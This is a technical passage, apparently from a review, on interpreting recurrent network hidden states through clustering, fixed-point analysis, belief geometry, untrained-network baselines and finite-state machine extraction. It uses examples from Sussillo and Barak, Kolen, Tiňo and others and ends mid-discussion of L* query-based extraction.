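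The number of clusters can therefore be higher or lower than the number of situations that matter for the task. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also suggested that goals and plans provide context for individual actions, much as preceding letters do for the next letter. If so, several clusters in an agent's hidden states may belong to a single goal that the agent adopted in different circumstances. Later researchers turned clusters of hidden states into finite-state machines, although John Kolen challenged this interpretation.

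### Fixed points and slow points

The grammar has a small set of separate nodes, but other tasks require a network to remember a quantity that can take any value. The network's hidden states may then spread along a line or surface without gaps, and a clustering algorithm will still divide them into groups. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying how the hidden state changes from one step to the next.

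Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, begin by looking for fixed points, which are states that do not change while the input stays constant. If we write the network's update as h_(t+1) = F(h_t, x_t), a fixed point h* with zero input satisfies F(h*, 0) = h*. To find such points, the researchers minimize a quantity based on the speed of the state. For a network that moves in discrete steps, it is

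q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, 0) − h‖²

The search starts from many states that the network visits during the task. It also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. The state changes so little at a slow point that the point may work as a memory for as long as the task requires.

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly. If δ is a small displacement from h*, then

δ_(t+1) ≈ J δ_t

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the current state on each number of the next. In certain directions, called eigenvectors, the update simply multiplies the displacement by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. The displacement dies away if the size of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If λ is very close to 1, the displacement persists, and the network can use that direction to store information. The time constant |1 / log|λ|| measures how long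 it lasts. It is about 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9 and about 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999.

An attractor is a fixed point to which the state returns after any small displacement. A saddle attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. Running the network usually leads to attractors but not to saddles, so searching for small values of q is especially useful for finding saddles.

Sussillo and Barak first applied the method to a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, +1 or −1, so the network had eight combinations to remember. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination, and most of the rest were saddles between them. They then gradually increased the strength of a pulse that should reverse one of the signs. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to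 a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to push it past the saddle and it settled at the new attractor.

Clustering suits this network well because the network spends most of its time near the eight attractors. A tree would probably show eight groups. It would miss the saddles, which the network passes only briefly, so we could not use it to work out how strong an input must be to change the memory. Similarly, clustering an agent's states could show that it has two goals without showing what makes it switch between them.

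Another network produced a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, and its states formed a loop for each frequency. A fixed point lay in the middle of each loop, far from the states the network visited, yet the linear approximation around it accurately predicted the frequency. Clustering would cut the loops into arcs or merge neighbouring loops. It could not find the fixed points, because it uses only the visited states.

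The clearest case of a continuum was a network of 100 units that received pulses of varying size and had to output the average of the last two, so it had to remember two numbers. Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional surface of slow points. Displacements persisted in two directions and decayed quickly in all the others. Only two of the points were truly fixed. From the others, the state drifted slowly over a 1,000-second run, but a normal trial took only about 30 seconds. K-means could divide this surface into any number of patches, but the boundaries would not correspond to anything in the network's computation.

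### A line instead of two groups

A task with only two answers may also produce a continuum of hidden states. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four recurrent architectures, including the LSTM and the GRU, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used three collections of reviews, and their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

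Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in the trained network's hidden states across 1,000 test reviews, while the states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions. On a PCA plot, the trained network's state started near the middle and moved a little with each informative word. Words such as "amazing" pushed it towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

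The researchers then searched for fixed points and found about 500 spread along a curve, an arrangement called a line attractor. When they stopped the input, the state came almost to rest within a few steps, wherever it had been. If the state is pushed off the line, it returns quickly, but it hardly moves along the line without new input, so its position along the line can hold a running total of the evidence.

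The eigenvalues were consistent with this account. Displacements in the slowest direction lasted for about 1,000 words and those in the next two for about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. Only a few directions could therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end. The slowest direction was aligned with the curve of fixed points, which was itself aligned with the weights that produced the network's answer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar results in all the architectures and collections they tested.

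Using k-means to divide these states into two clusters would probably split the line in half, and the labels "positive" and "negative" would fit the halves well. The film review that Dong and colleagues divided into two clusters may be an example of this. But states just on either side of the boundary would be almost identical, and both would mean that the evidence was nearly balanced. The tree would not show that its main division ran through the middle of a continuum.

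The line can also hide smaller effects. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The network again had a line attractor, and it also had faster modes associated with the two modifiers. Because the modifiers' effects have to fade quickly, they may contribute little to the distances between states and hardly show up in a tree, even though they determine how far and in which direction the next word moves the state.

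With more categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that a task with N categories typically produces a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, so three categories give a triangle. States from the ends of clear-cut texts might form three groups near its corners, but those from the middle of a text could lie anywhere inside. An agent still working out which of three objects to fetch might have similar intermediate states, so whether an analyst sees three goals or a continuum could depend on which steps they select.

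### Beliefs as positions

Many sequences come from a source that nobody can observe directly. A hidden Markov model describes such a source as a set of modes, each with its own probabilities for the next symbol and the next mode. (These modes are usually called "hidden states", but they are distinct from a network's hidden-state activations.) An observer who knows the model can calculate the probability of each mode from the symbols so far. These probabilities are the observer's belief, in the same sense as an agent's belief about its environment.

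Suppose a source has two modes, A and B. In mode A it emits the letter a 80% of the time and b otherwise, and in mode B it does the reverse. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching modes. We start with a belief of 0.5 in mode A. When we see an a, the belief rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.74 because the source may have switched before the next letter. After allowing for another possible switch, a second a would raise the belief to 0.84, while a b would lower it to 0.43.

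In general, we write the belief as a row vector η and use a matrix T^(x) for each symbol x. Its entries give the probability that the source emits x and moves from one mode to another. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two modes, all the beliefs lie on a line segment. With three, they lie inside a triangle and can form an intricate pattern, sometimes a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) uses the name "belief state geometry" for this arrangement. That work concerns transformers, which process sequences without passing a single hidden state from step to step.

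There is good reason to expect similar patterns in recurrent networks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that two contexts with nearby vectors of this kind must lead to similar predictions about the future. Conversely, if a recurrent network predicts well at every later step, its hidden state has to distinguish between histories that lead to different futures, though it could still store that information in a tangled form.

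Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested how the information is laid out in transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol, then fitted a single linear map, plus a constant, from the activations to the correct beliefs. The map closely reproduced the expected patterns, including the fractal for a source with three modes. The fit was much worse for untrained, randomly initialized networks, so the architecture alone did not produce the match.

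A hidden Markov model would need infinitely many modes to generate the sequences from two of the sources in these experiments, although a short list of numbers is enough to predict them. Physicists use the same mathematics to describe the state of a quantum system, which explains the paper's title, but the networks ran on ordinary computers. In the example with a single quantum bit, the correct beliefs fill part of a disc, and the trained networks' activations also mapped onto this disc.

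When a source's belief states form a fractal, no number of clusters could be the right one. A tree of clusters might also be misleading, even if the source has three modes. The latest symbol has a large effect on the belief, so the fractal can have three large clumps, one for each possible last symbol, with smaller clumps inside them for the symbols before it. A researcher who knew that the source had three modes might easily mistake the tree's three main branches for those modes, when the branches correspond to the last symbol.

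The linear map avoids this mistake, but only because Riechers and colleagues knew the source and could calculate the correct belief after every symbol. The map is a probe with beliefs as its labels, so a good fit does not establish that the network uses those beliefs.

### Five modes but no extra clusters

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. The networks received only random noise as input. Since there was no single correct sequence, the training compared batches of their output with batches from the hidden Markov model. For their main analyses, they used networks with 150 hidden units.

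Without noise, the state of such a network always settled at a single fixed point, so the network did not have an attractor for each mode in the way that the three-bit memory had one for each combination of signs. With noise, the state moved around a closed loop. In the network that imitated two modes, the state lingered in two slow regions, each associated with a different output, and crossed quickly between them.

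The researchers divided the states by how many steps the network would typically take to change its most likely output. In the slow regions, which they call clusters, the change took more than eight steps. In the neighboring "kick-zones", it took between two and eight, and the right noise could push the state out of the slow region. Once through a kick-zone, the state crossed to the other side in fewer than two steps, almost regardless of further noise.

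In the two-mode network, six units controlled the crossings, three for each direction. Torre and colleagues found that silencing these units while the network ran kept the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made the state overshoot the opposite region. Cutting off the noise that reached these units through a larger group of neurons also stopped the switching, but similar changes to neurons outside that group did not.

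A cluster tree would probably find the slow regions, because the network spends so much time there. It might put the few kick-zone states, which explain the switching, in the nearest large group or treat them as outliers. The number of groups could be wrong too. The researchers also trained networks to imitate chains of three, four and five modes, in which the middle modes had output probabilities between those at the two ends. These networks developed no extra slow regions. The intermediate probabilities came from how the output weights lined up with the loop, so an analyst who counted clusters would have concluded that the five-mode source had only two modes.

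Clustering would also make this network look much like the three-bit memory, since both have dense groups of states associated with particular outputs. But when the input stops, the memory network stays in its current group, while the other network leaves its group and settles at its single fixed point. If two groups in an agent's hidden states seem to correspond to two goals, stopping the input could show whether the agent keeps each goal without further input.

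## Do the clusters come from learning?

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found that hidden states in a trained network grouped by grammar node. Kolen (1994) argued in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that such clusters also form in recurrent networks that have learned nothing, so training may not explain them. If he was right, finding groups of similar hidden states in an agent is not enough to show that it has learned to represent its goals.

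### Clusters in a random network

Kolen built a network with two hidden units, drew its weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and never trained it. He then fed it every string of up to eight letters that Reber's grammar allows and plotted the hidden states, which formed distinct clumps. The cluster tree grouped the states by the latest letter and then, within each group, largely by the letter before it.

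These clumps can easily be mistaken for learned grammar nodes, because the last two letters of a string determine its node. For example, a string ending in X may be at either of two nodes, but it is always at one if it ends in TX or SX and at the other if it ends in XX or PX. (Kolen's tree lists PV under two nodes, apparently because his version of the grammar had one arrow reversed.) So a researcher who checked what the members of a small clump had in common would usually find that they shared a node, even though the network had no information about the grammar.

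Kolen also fed the network letters in random order, ignored the first 100 states and plotted the next 500. The plot looked much like the one for grammatical strings. He got similar clumps from another kind of network, in which each letter has its own matrix of recurrent weights.

### Why shared inputs bring states together

Suppose a network reaches state h_(t-1) after one history and h′_(t-1) after another, then receives the same input x_t in both cases. The terms U x_t and b are the same in both, so before the nonlinear function g is applied, the two results differ only by W(h_(t-1) − h′_(t-1)).

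Kolen's network used the sigmoid, g(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is g(a)(1 − g(a)), which is never more than 1/4, so it shrinks any difference between two numbers to a quarter or less. Multiplying by W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor called the norm of W, written ‖W‖. Together, these facts give

‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / 4) ‖h_(t-1) − h′_(t-1)‖

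If the norm is 2, each shared input at least halves the distance between the states, so three reduce it to an eighth or less. A function that always shrinks the distance between points by at least some fixed factor is called a contraction. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) notes that many authors have proved a condition of this kind for networks that update in discrete steps.

The weights Kolen lists for his network have a norm of about 1.09, so each shared letter reduces the distance between two states to at most 27% of what it was. Two states in the unit square can be at most 1.41 apart, so they are at most 0.39 apart after one shared letter, 0.11 after two, and 0.03 after three.

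A contraction also has only one fixed point for each constant input, and the state approaches it from any starting point. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989), in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, saw this when they gave untrained networks the same letter repeatedly. The state stopped changing, to two decimal places, after an average of three repetitions with three hidden units and eight with 15.

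The limit of 1/4 is specific to the sigmoid. The slopes of tanh and ReLU can reach 1, so for them the same argument requires a norm below 1. Training can also make the weights so large that the update is no longer a contraction. For instance, Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory has eight attractors when its input is zero, which a contraction could not have.

### Addresses in a fractal

The inequality explains why histories with the same ending lead to similar states. To explain the arrangement of the whole set of states, Kolen used the theory of iterated function systems, which studies what happens when several contractions are applied over and over in varying order. His example has three:

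f_1(x, y) = (0.5x, 0.5y + 0.5)

f_2(x, y) = (0.5x, 0.5y)

f_3(x, y) = (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y)

Each function shrinks the unit square to half its width and height and puts the copy in a different corner. Applying the functions in every possible order produces a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle. If f_1 was applied last, the point is in the upper left quarter of the square, wherever it was before. If f_2 was applied just before f_1, the point is in a smaller square inside that quarter, with x between 0 and 0.25 and y between 0.5 and 0.75. The sequence of functions, read backwards from the latest, is therefore an address that locates the point more and more precisely.

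A recurrent network with a finite set of input letters works in the same way, because each letter selects a function that maps the current state to the next. The address of a hidden state is the string of letters read backwards. The latest letter determines the large region, the letter before it determines a smaller region inside that one, and so on. A cluster tree of an untrained network shows this same nested arrangement.

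The regions also have to be separate. In a network with very small weights, every letter moves the state to almost the same place, and the regions may overlap. Kolen writes that the clustering "comes for free" once the regions stop overlapping. He suggests that separating them takes up much of the training time, since most networks start with small weights.

### What training changes

Kolen concluded that the best-known discovery about trained recurrent networks was a property they had before training. He thought training mainly adjusted how the network turned its hidden states into outputs. His own cluster tree gives a reason to doubt this. The random network sorts states by letter first, so states that belong to a single grammar node are split among the branches for T, P and X. The trained network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues grouped such states together.

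In their 1989 report, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues followed this change during training on a reduced version of the grammar. Before training, the tree had a cluster for each letter, subdivided by the preceding letters, much as Kolen later described. After 100 passes through the training strings, letters with similar continuations, such as S and P or T and V, had moved together, and the information about earlier letters had almost vanished. After about 700 passes, the network separated the first S in a string from the second. The second S clustered with the second V, because the string can end after either.

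The 1989 trees therefore show two effects of learning that contraction does not explain. Learning grouped states with different recent inputs because they required the same prediction, and it separated states with the same latest letter because they required different predictions. A goal should have similar effects on an agent's hidden states. States in which the agent is heading for the door should have something in common across different rooms, and they should differ from states in which it faces the same wall but is heading for the box.

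### Word classes from averaging

A cluster tree of averaged states can also mislead because averaging can create word classes without any learning. Elman credits Tony Plate with this warning in a footnote.

To see why, we can treat a word's average state as the sum of two parts, one from the word itself and one from the words that usually precede it. In an untrained network, the parts from the words themselves are random, so we can assume that every pair of these parts is 1 apart. Two nouns tend to follow the same words, so their context parts are nearly equal and the nouns stay about 1 apart. A noun and a verb follow different words. If their context parts are 0.5 apart, in a direction perpendicular to the difference between their word parts, the two words are √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, apart. The tree would then merge nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. Variation in context could easily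 hide such a small difference among individual occurrences, but averaging removes most of that variation.

Plate's argument also weakens the evidence from the invented word "zog". "Zog" came after the same words as "man", so the average states of the two words might have had similar positions in an untrained network too.

Elman recommends checking the averages by clustering individual occurrences. Each occurrence should always be closer to others of the same word than to those of different words. His trained network passed this test, but an untrained network probably would too, since its states group first by the latest input. The test can rule out that averaging has hidden overlap between the states of different words, but it can't rule out that the groups existed before training. To check that, Elman would have needed the same two trees from the network before training.

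The same problem can arise if a researcher averages an agent's hidden states by the object in view. Keys and boxes might be grouped together only because the agent usually approaches both through a corridor.

### The untrained network as a baseline

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková accept Kolen's observation but argue that the clusters in an untrained network are meaningful, because they group histories by their most recent symbols, which often predict the next symbol well.

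A Markov model of order L predicts the next symbol by counting what followed the last L symbols in the training data. When L is large, there are too many possible contexts to count what followed each one. A variable memory length Markov model therefore uses older symbols only where they change the prediction. K-means does something similar with the states of an untrained network. Where many histories share a long ending, their states are densely packed, so the algorithm puts more centres there and distinguishes the histories by older symbols.

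To measure how well the clusters predict the next symbol, Tiňo and colleagues ran a training sequence through a network and divided its hidden states into up to 300 clusters with k-means. For each cluster, they counted which symbols came next. On a test sequence, they let the network update its state as usual, found the nearest cluster centre, and predicted the next symbol from that cluster's counts. They did this with networks of 16 hidden units, before and after training, and averaged the results over ten runs. The starting weights were between −0.5 and 0.5, so a typical recurrent weight matrix would have had a norm slightly above 2 before training. Each symbol that two sequences shared would then have reduced the distance between their hidden states to not much more than half its previous value.

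One sequence recorded changes in a chaotic laser's activity, sorted into four symbols. The other was a stream of strings such as 122443, in which the second half mirrors the first, with 3 in place of 1 and 4 in place of 2. Predicting the second half requires remembering the whole first half, so no model with a fixed memory limit can do it for strings of every length. The scores below are the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the method gave to the symbol that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that gave all four symbols equal probability would score 1.

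| Method | Laser | Mirrored strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable memory length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the untrained clusters did better than the Markov model, and training improved the score by only 0.03. A researcher who saw only the trained networks might have credited training with structure that was mostly there beforehand. Training helped more on the mirrored strings. Tiňo and colleagues calculated that the best possible score there was 0.477, and training removed more than four fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters' score and that limit. The trained networks also needed fewer clusters, reaching 0.51 with 20 to 140, whereas the untrained networks depended much more on having a large number.

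Kolen therefore disagrees with Tiňo and colleagues more about what makes a cluster meaningful than about the facts. If a cluster only has to help predict the next symbol, many clusters in untrained networks qualify. But to find out what a network has learned, a researcher has to measure how much its clusters improve on those of an untrained network.

A goal set early in an episode suits this comparison because an untrained network of this kind soon loses information about it. Suppose an untrained agent has 16 sigmoid units and a recurrent weight matrix with a norm of 2. It sees a green or red light on the first step, then receives the same 20 observations in either case. The two resulting states can be at most 4 apart after the light and at most 0.000004 apart after the 20 steps. If the trained agent's states still form separate groups for the two colours after those steps, training must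 have produced the separation.

### Controls for a claim about a goal

Suppose a researcher clusters the hidden states of an agent trained with the light and finds one group for trips to the door and another for trips to the box. One control is to repeat the analysis on untrained networks with the same architecture, using the trained agent's recorded observations as input, because an untrained agent would act differently and see different things. If the untrained networks' states form the same two groups, the architecture and the observations are enough to explain the result.

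*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such a comparison into a significance test. The name comes from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researcher chooses a score T, such as how well the clusters match the two destinations, and calculates it for the trained network and for B randomized ones. The p-value is

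p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In one experiment, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a transformer language model. The probes did better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better on the trained model than on 100 randomized copies at any layer. Comparing a result only with random guessing can therefore greatly exaggerate what a network has learned.

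How the weights are randomized also matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It compared trained language models with the same models at the start of training, and with copies whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The copies resembled the trained models more closely than the models at the start of training did. In recurrent networks, the size of the weights affects how fast old information fades, so ideally a researcher should use both kinds of control.

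Heap and colleagues also found that features from random models often got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, although the random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few specific words or word fragments. Like Kolen's clusters, these features were easy to name because they mostly reflected the current input.

Another control is a network trained on shuffled data. For the agent with the light, the researcher could choose the rewarded destination at random in each episode, regardless of the colour. The training is otherwise the same, but the light no longer predicts the reward. If this network's states still separate by colour as clearly as the original agent's, the groups may reflect a memory of the light that has nothing to do with a goal. Without retraining, the researcher can also shuffle the original agent's destination labels between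 episodes before scoring the clusters, to see how good a match could arise by chance. Each episode's labels should stay together, because neighbouring steps have similar states, and shuffling individual steps would make almost any grouping look significant.

The researcher can also cluster the raw recent inputs without the network, for example the last five observations and actions joined into one vector. If these vectors form the same groups, the clusters show only what the agent has just seen and done. This is likely right after the light, when the inputs include its colour, and near the end of an episode, when the door or the box is in view. The steps in between are the most informative, because the recent inputs are the same for both destinations. If the hidden states still differ there, the network must be carrying information from earlier, though that could be the colour of the light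 rather than a goal.

Finally, the researcher should train several agents from different random starting weights and run the clustering more than once on each. If the two groups appear in only one agent out of ten, they may be due to chance in its starting weights or in the clustering. But repetition doesn't replace the other controls, because contraction should produce groups in almost every agent, including those that have learned nothing.

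## Can clusters be read as the states of a machine?

Controls can show that training produced a set of clusters, but not how the network uses them in its computation. One proposal is that the clusters act as the states of a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input. If we mark some states as accepting, the machine sorts input sequences into those that end in an accepting state and those that don't. If we instead give every state an output, such as an action, we get a Moore machine, which can control an agent. A machine with a dozen states fits on one page, and a person can trace it by hand to predict what the network will do.

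### Building the machine

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even. We run it on many strings, record the hidden state after every symbol, and use k-means to sort the hidden states into four clusters. Recent inputs strongly affect the hidden state, so the clusters may differ in the latest symbol as well as in the count:

| Cluster | What its members share | Network's answer | Next cluster after 0 | Next cluster after 1 |
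|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even, last symbol 0 | yes | A | D |
| B | even, last symbol 1 | yes | A | D |
| C | odd, last symbol 0 | no | C | B |
| D | odd, last symbol 1 | no | C | B |

The last two columns come from counting, as Hou and Zhou (2018) describe in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*. For each symbol s, let N_s(i, k) be the number of times the network moved from cluster i to cluster k on reading s. The machine keeps only the most frequent move:

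T(i, s) = the k for which N_s(i, k) is largest

If 97 moves from B on a 0 led to A and three led to C, the machine would always go from B to A on a 0. The three exceptions may arise because k-means put a few hidden states on the wrong side of a boundary. To find the accepting states, Hou and Zhou pass each cluster's centre through the network's classifier. They also add a start state for the moment before the first symbol.

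This machine is larger than necessary. A and B give the same answer, and each symbol takes both to the same state, so they behave identically on any future input. Minimization merges such states. A standard procedure groups the states by output, here {A, B} and {C, D}, and then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol. Neither group needs splitting, which leaves two states, "even" and "odd".

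Finally, the researcher runs the machine and the network on new strings. The machine's fidelity is the share of strings on which they agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful copy also repeats the network's mistakes.

### From grids to k-means

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) concluded in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, from experiments with Reber's grammar, that a small SRN can closely approximate a finite-state machine. They compared the clusters with a grammar they already knew. Other researchers tried to recover the machine from the network. For example, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained networks on strings of 0s and 1s, only some of which belonged to a simple language.

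In 1996 Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles published a method that needs no clustering algorithm. It divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the box that contains the network's initial state, it tries every input symbol, records which box the next hidden state is in, and does the same from each new box. A single hidden state represents each box. Omlin and Giles used networks with eight hidden units, so two intervals per unit give at most 256 boxes, but with 100 units there would be about 10^30.

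K-means avoids this explosion, but the researcher has to choose k. Das and Mozer built the clustering into training instead. Their network treats each hidden state as a noisy copy of one of a finite set of states and learns to recover the original.

Hou and Zhou applied the approach to gated networks. In one task, the network had to say whether a string of 5 to 20 symbols contained three consecutive zeros. The smallest correct machine has four states. Three track whether the current run has zero, one or two zeros, and the fourth records that the string has already contained three in a row. The extracted machines needed many more states to classify even 70% of the test strings correctly. With k-means, the average over five runs was 14 clusters for a network with a single gate, 32 for an LSTM and 72 for an SRN. For a GRU, 200 clusters were not enough in three of the five runs. The networks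 also made errors on this task, but Hou and Zhou attribute some of the machines' errors to having discarded rare transitions.

On film reviews, they tried 2 to 20 clusters and got the best results with 2. Words that moved the machine to its accepting state were mostly positive, and words that moved it to the other state were mostly negative. Dong and colleagues report that such machines agreed with the network on only about 70% of the reviews, even in the training data, where chance agreement would be 50%. A deterministic machine cannot represent a word that usually, but not always, changes the verdict. Their own machines attach a probability to each move, which in their comparison raised average agreement with the network on real text from below 60% to over 90%. The two states may also be just the two halves of a line attractor.

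In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) started from the machine that had generated the training strings and trained a decoder to map the SRN's hidden states to the machine's states. According to Muškardin and colleagues, a linear decoder could do this, although it sometimes had to treat several of the machine's states as one. However, training a decoder requires the machine's states as labels, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar network doesn't have.

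### Testing the clustering hypothesis

These methods assume that hidden states form groups whose members have the same meaning for the task, which Muškardin and colleagues called the "clustering hypothesis". They tested it on 59 regular languages, which are the languages that a finite-state machine can recognize. Five came from earlier work and the rest from randomly generated machines with up to 12 states. For each language, they trained two networks of each type and size, using three sizes and four types: SRNs with tanh units, SRNs with ReLU units, LSTMs and GRUs. They analyzed the 1,350 of these 1,416 networks that classified at least 80% of new strings correctly.

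The researchers ran each network alongside the smallest correct machine on 2,000 strings. They labelled every hidden state, about 10,000 per network, with the machine's state at that moment. They then clustered the hidden states without the labels and used the labels to score the result. If n_k is the number of hidden states in cluster k, n_(q,k) is the number of those with label q, and |Q| is the number of states in the machine, the cluster's ambiguity is

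amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_(q,k) / n_k) log_|Q| (n_(q,k) / n_k)

This is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A cluster with only one label scores 0, and one that contains all the labels equally often scores 1. If the machine has four states and 90% of a cluster's members belong to one of them and 10% to another, the score is 0.23. To score a whole clustering, the researchers average over the clusters, weighting each by its size:

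wamb = Σ_k n_k amb(k) / Σ_k n_k

Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the labels, separated the machine's states perfectly in 91% of the networks. The information was therefore almost always there in a simple form. K-means had a harder time finding it:

| Clusters per true state | Average number of clusters | Networks clustered perfectly | Mean weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
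| 1 | 8.5 | 49 (4%) | 0.395 |
| 2 | 16 | 209 (15%) | 0.200 |
| 4 | 33 | 432 (32%) | 0.068 |
| 6 | 50 | 629 (47%) | 0.032 |
| 8 | 67 | 783 (58%) | 0.018 |

K-means almost always mixed different states together when it used one cluster per state, but did well on average with eight clusters per state. The average score was 0.018, which for a machine with eight states corresponds to clusters in which about 0.6% of the members belong to a second state. But the worst network scored 0.67, equivalent to every cluster containing four of the eight states in equal parts. A researcher could not have told from the clusters alone that this network's states were mixed.

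Mean shift scored even higher, but with much smaller clusters. At its finest setting it produced a perfect clustering for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, which beats logistic regression even though mean shift had no labels. The researchers had reduced the sample to about 2,500 hidden states to save time, and mean shift divided these into 391 clusters on average and 1,448 in one case. A cluster with a single member can't be ambiguous, so a method that hardly groups anything gets an almost perfect score. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their evidence for the hypothesis. The k-means result is more informative, because its 67 clusters hold about 150 hidden states each.

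Two of their findings support the use of clusters as states. When they turned perfect clusterings into machines by Hou and Zhou's method, the machines were too large, but minimizing them gave the correct ones. Clusters also became less ambiguous as networks became more accurate during training, with rank correlations between accuracy and ambiguity of −0.87 to −0.96 in examples of three architectures. If clusters only reflected recent inputs, as they do in an untrained network, they would not necessarily become less ambiguous as accuracy improved.

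Clusters were clearest in GRUs and most ambiguous in SRNs with ReLU units. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh may help clusters form because hidden states can gather near its limits, while ReLU has no upper limit.

This test set k to the number of states in the correct machine and used that machine's labels to compute the ambiguity score. A researcher studying an agent would have neither the number of states nor the labels. They could still vary k and measure fidelity, but fidelity may be high on ordinary episodes and low on rare ones.

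### Fool's gold

A clustering algorithm groups hidden states that are close together. But in automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that closeness does not guarantee this.

One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Suppose we can see only whether the number is in the lowest third (A), the middle third (B) or the highest third (C). From A, 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is still in A, but 0.2 moves to 0.4, which is in B. Numbers in B move to C or A, and those in C move to B or C. The rule is deterministic, but the extracted machine appears not to be, because each state has two possible next states. Smaller regions wouldn't help, because the rule doubles each region's width, so numbers from one region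 always land in more than one region of that size.

Recurrent networks can behave like this too. Kolen ran a network of three tanh units, without input, from a thousand starting states within a ball of radius 0.01. The outputs were all the same after one step but began to differ at the seventh. By the fiftieth step, the states had spread over the whole region the network visits. Any cluster containing the original ball would have combined states that later led to different outputs.

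This objection does not apply to networks whose update is a contraction. A researcher can check a trained agent by adding a little noise to its hidden state, replaying the same observations, and seeing whether the difference from the original run grows.

Kolen's other objection is that extraction can create complexity. Suppose an observer notes at regular intervals whether a white dot on a turning bicycle wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). At a constant speed, each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, such as rrrrrlllll, and the two lengths differ by at most one. Across wheels of many different speeds, the runs can have any length. No finite-state machine can check such strings, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of r's to compare them with the l's. The strings form a context-free language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the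 records form a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. The wheels are the same in both cases, so the extra complexity comes entirely from how the observer divided the circle.

Extracting a machine from clusters can also hide a network's complexity. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. A network that checks whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's might store its count as a position in activation space that shifts with every letter. Clustering would divide these positions into a fixed number of groups, and the resulting machine would fail on longer runs that the network handled correctly.

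Kolen conceded that these problems may not matter to an engineer who uses the network only to find a finite-state machine, but they do matter to someone who wants to know how the network works. For that purpose, he recommended studying the network as a dynamical system, which is roughly what Sussillo and Barak later did by analyzing fixed points.

### Questioning the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted machines from trained networks without relying on distances between hidden states. They used L*, an algorithm that learns a machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language, and the trained network answers by classifying it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, requests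 a string that the machine gets wrong.

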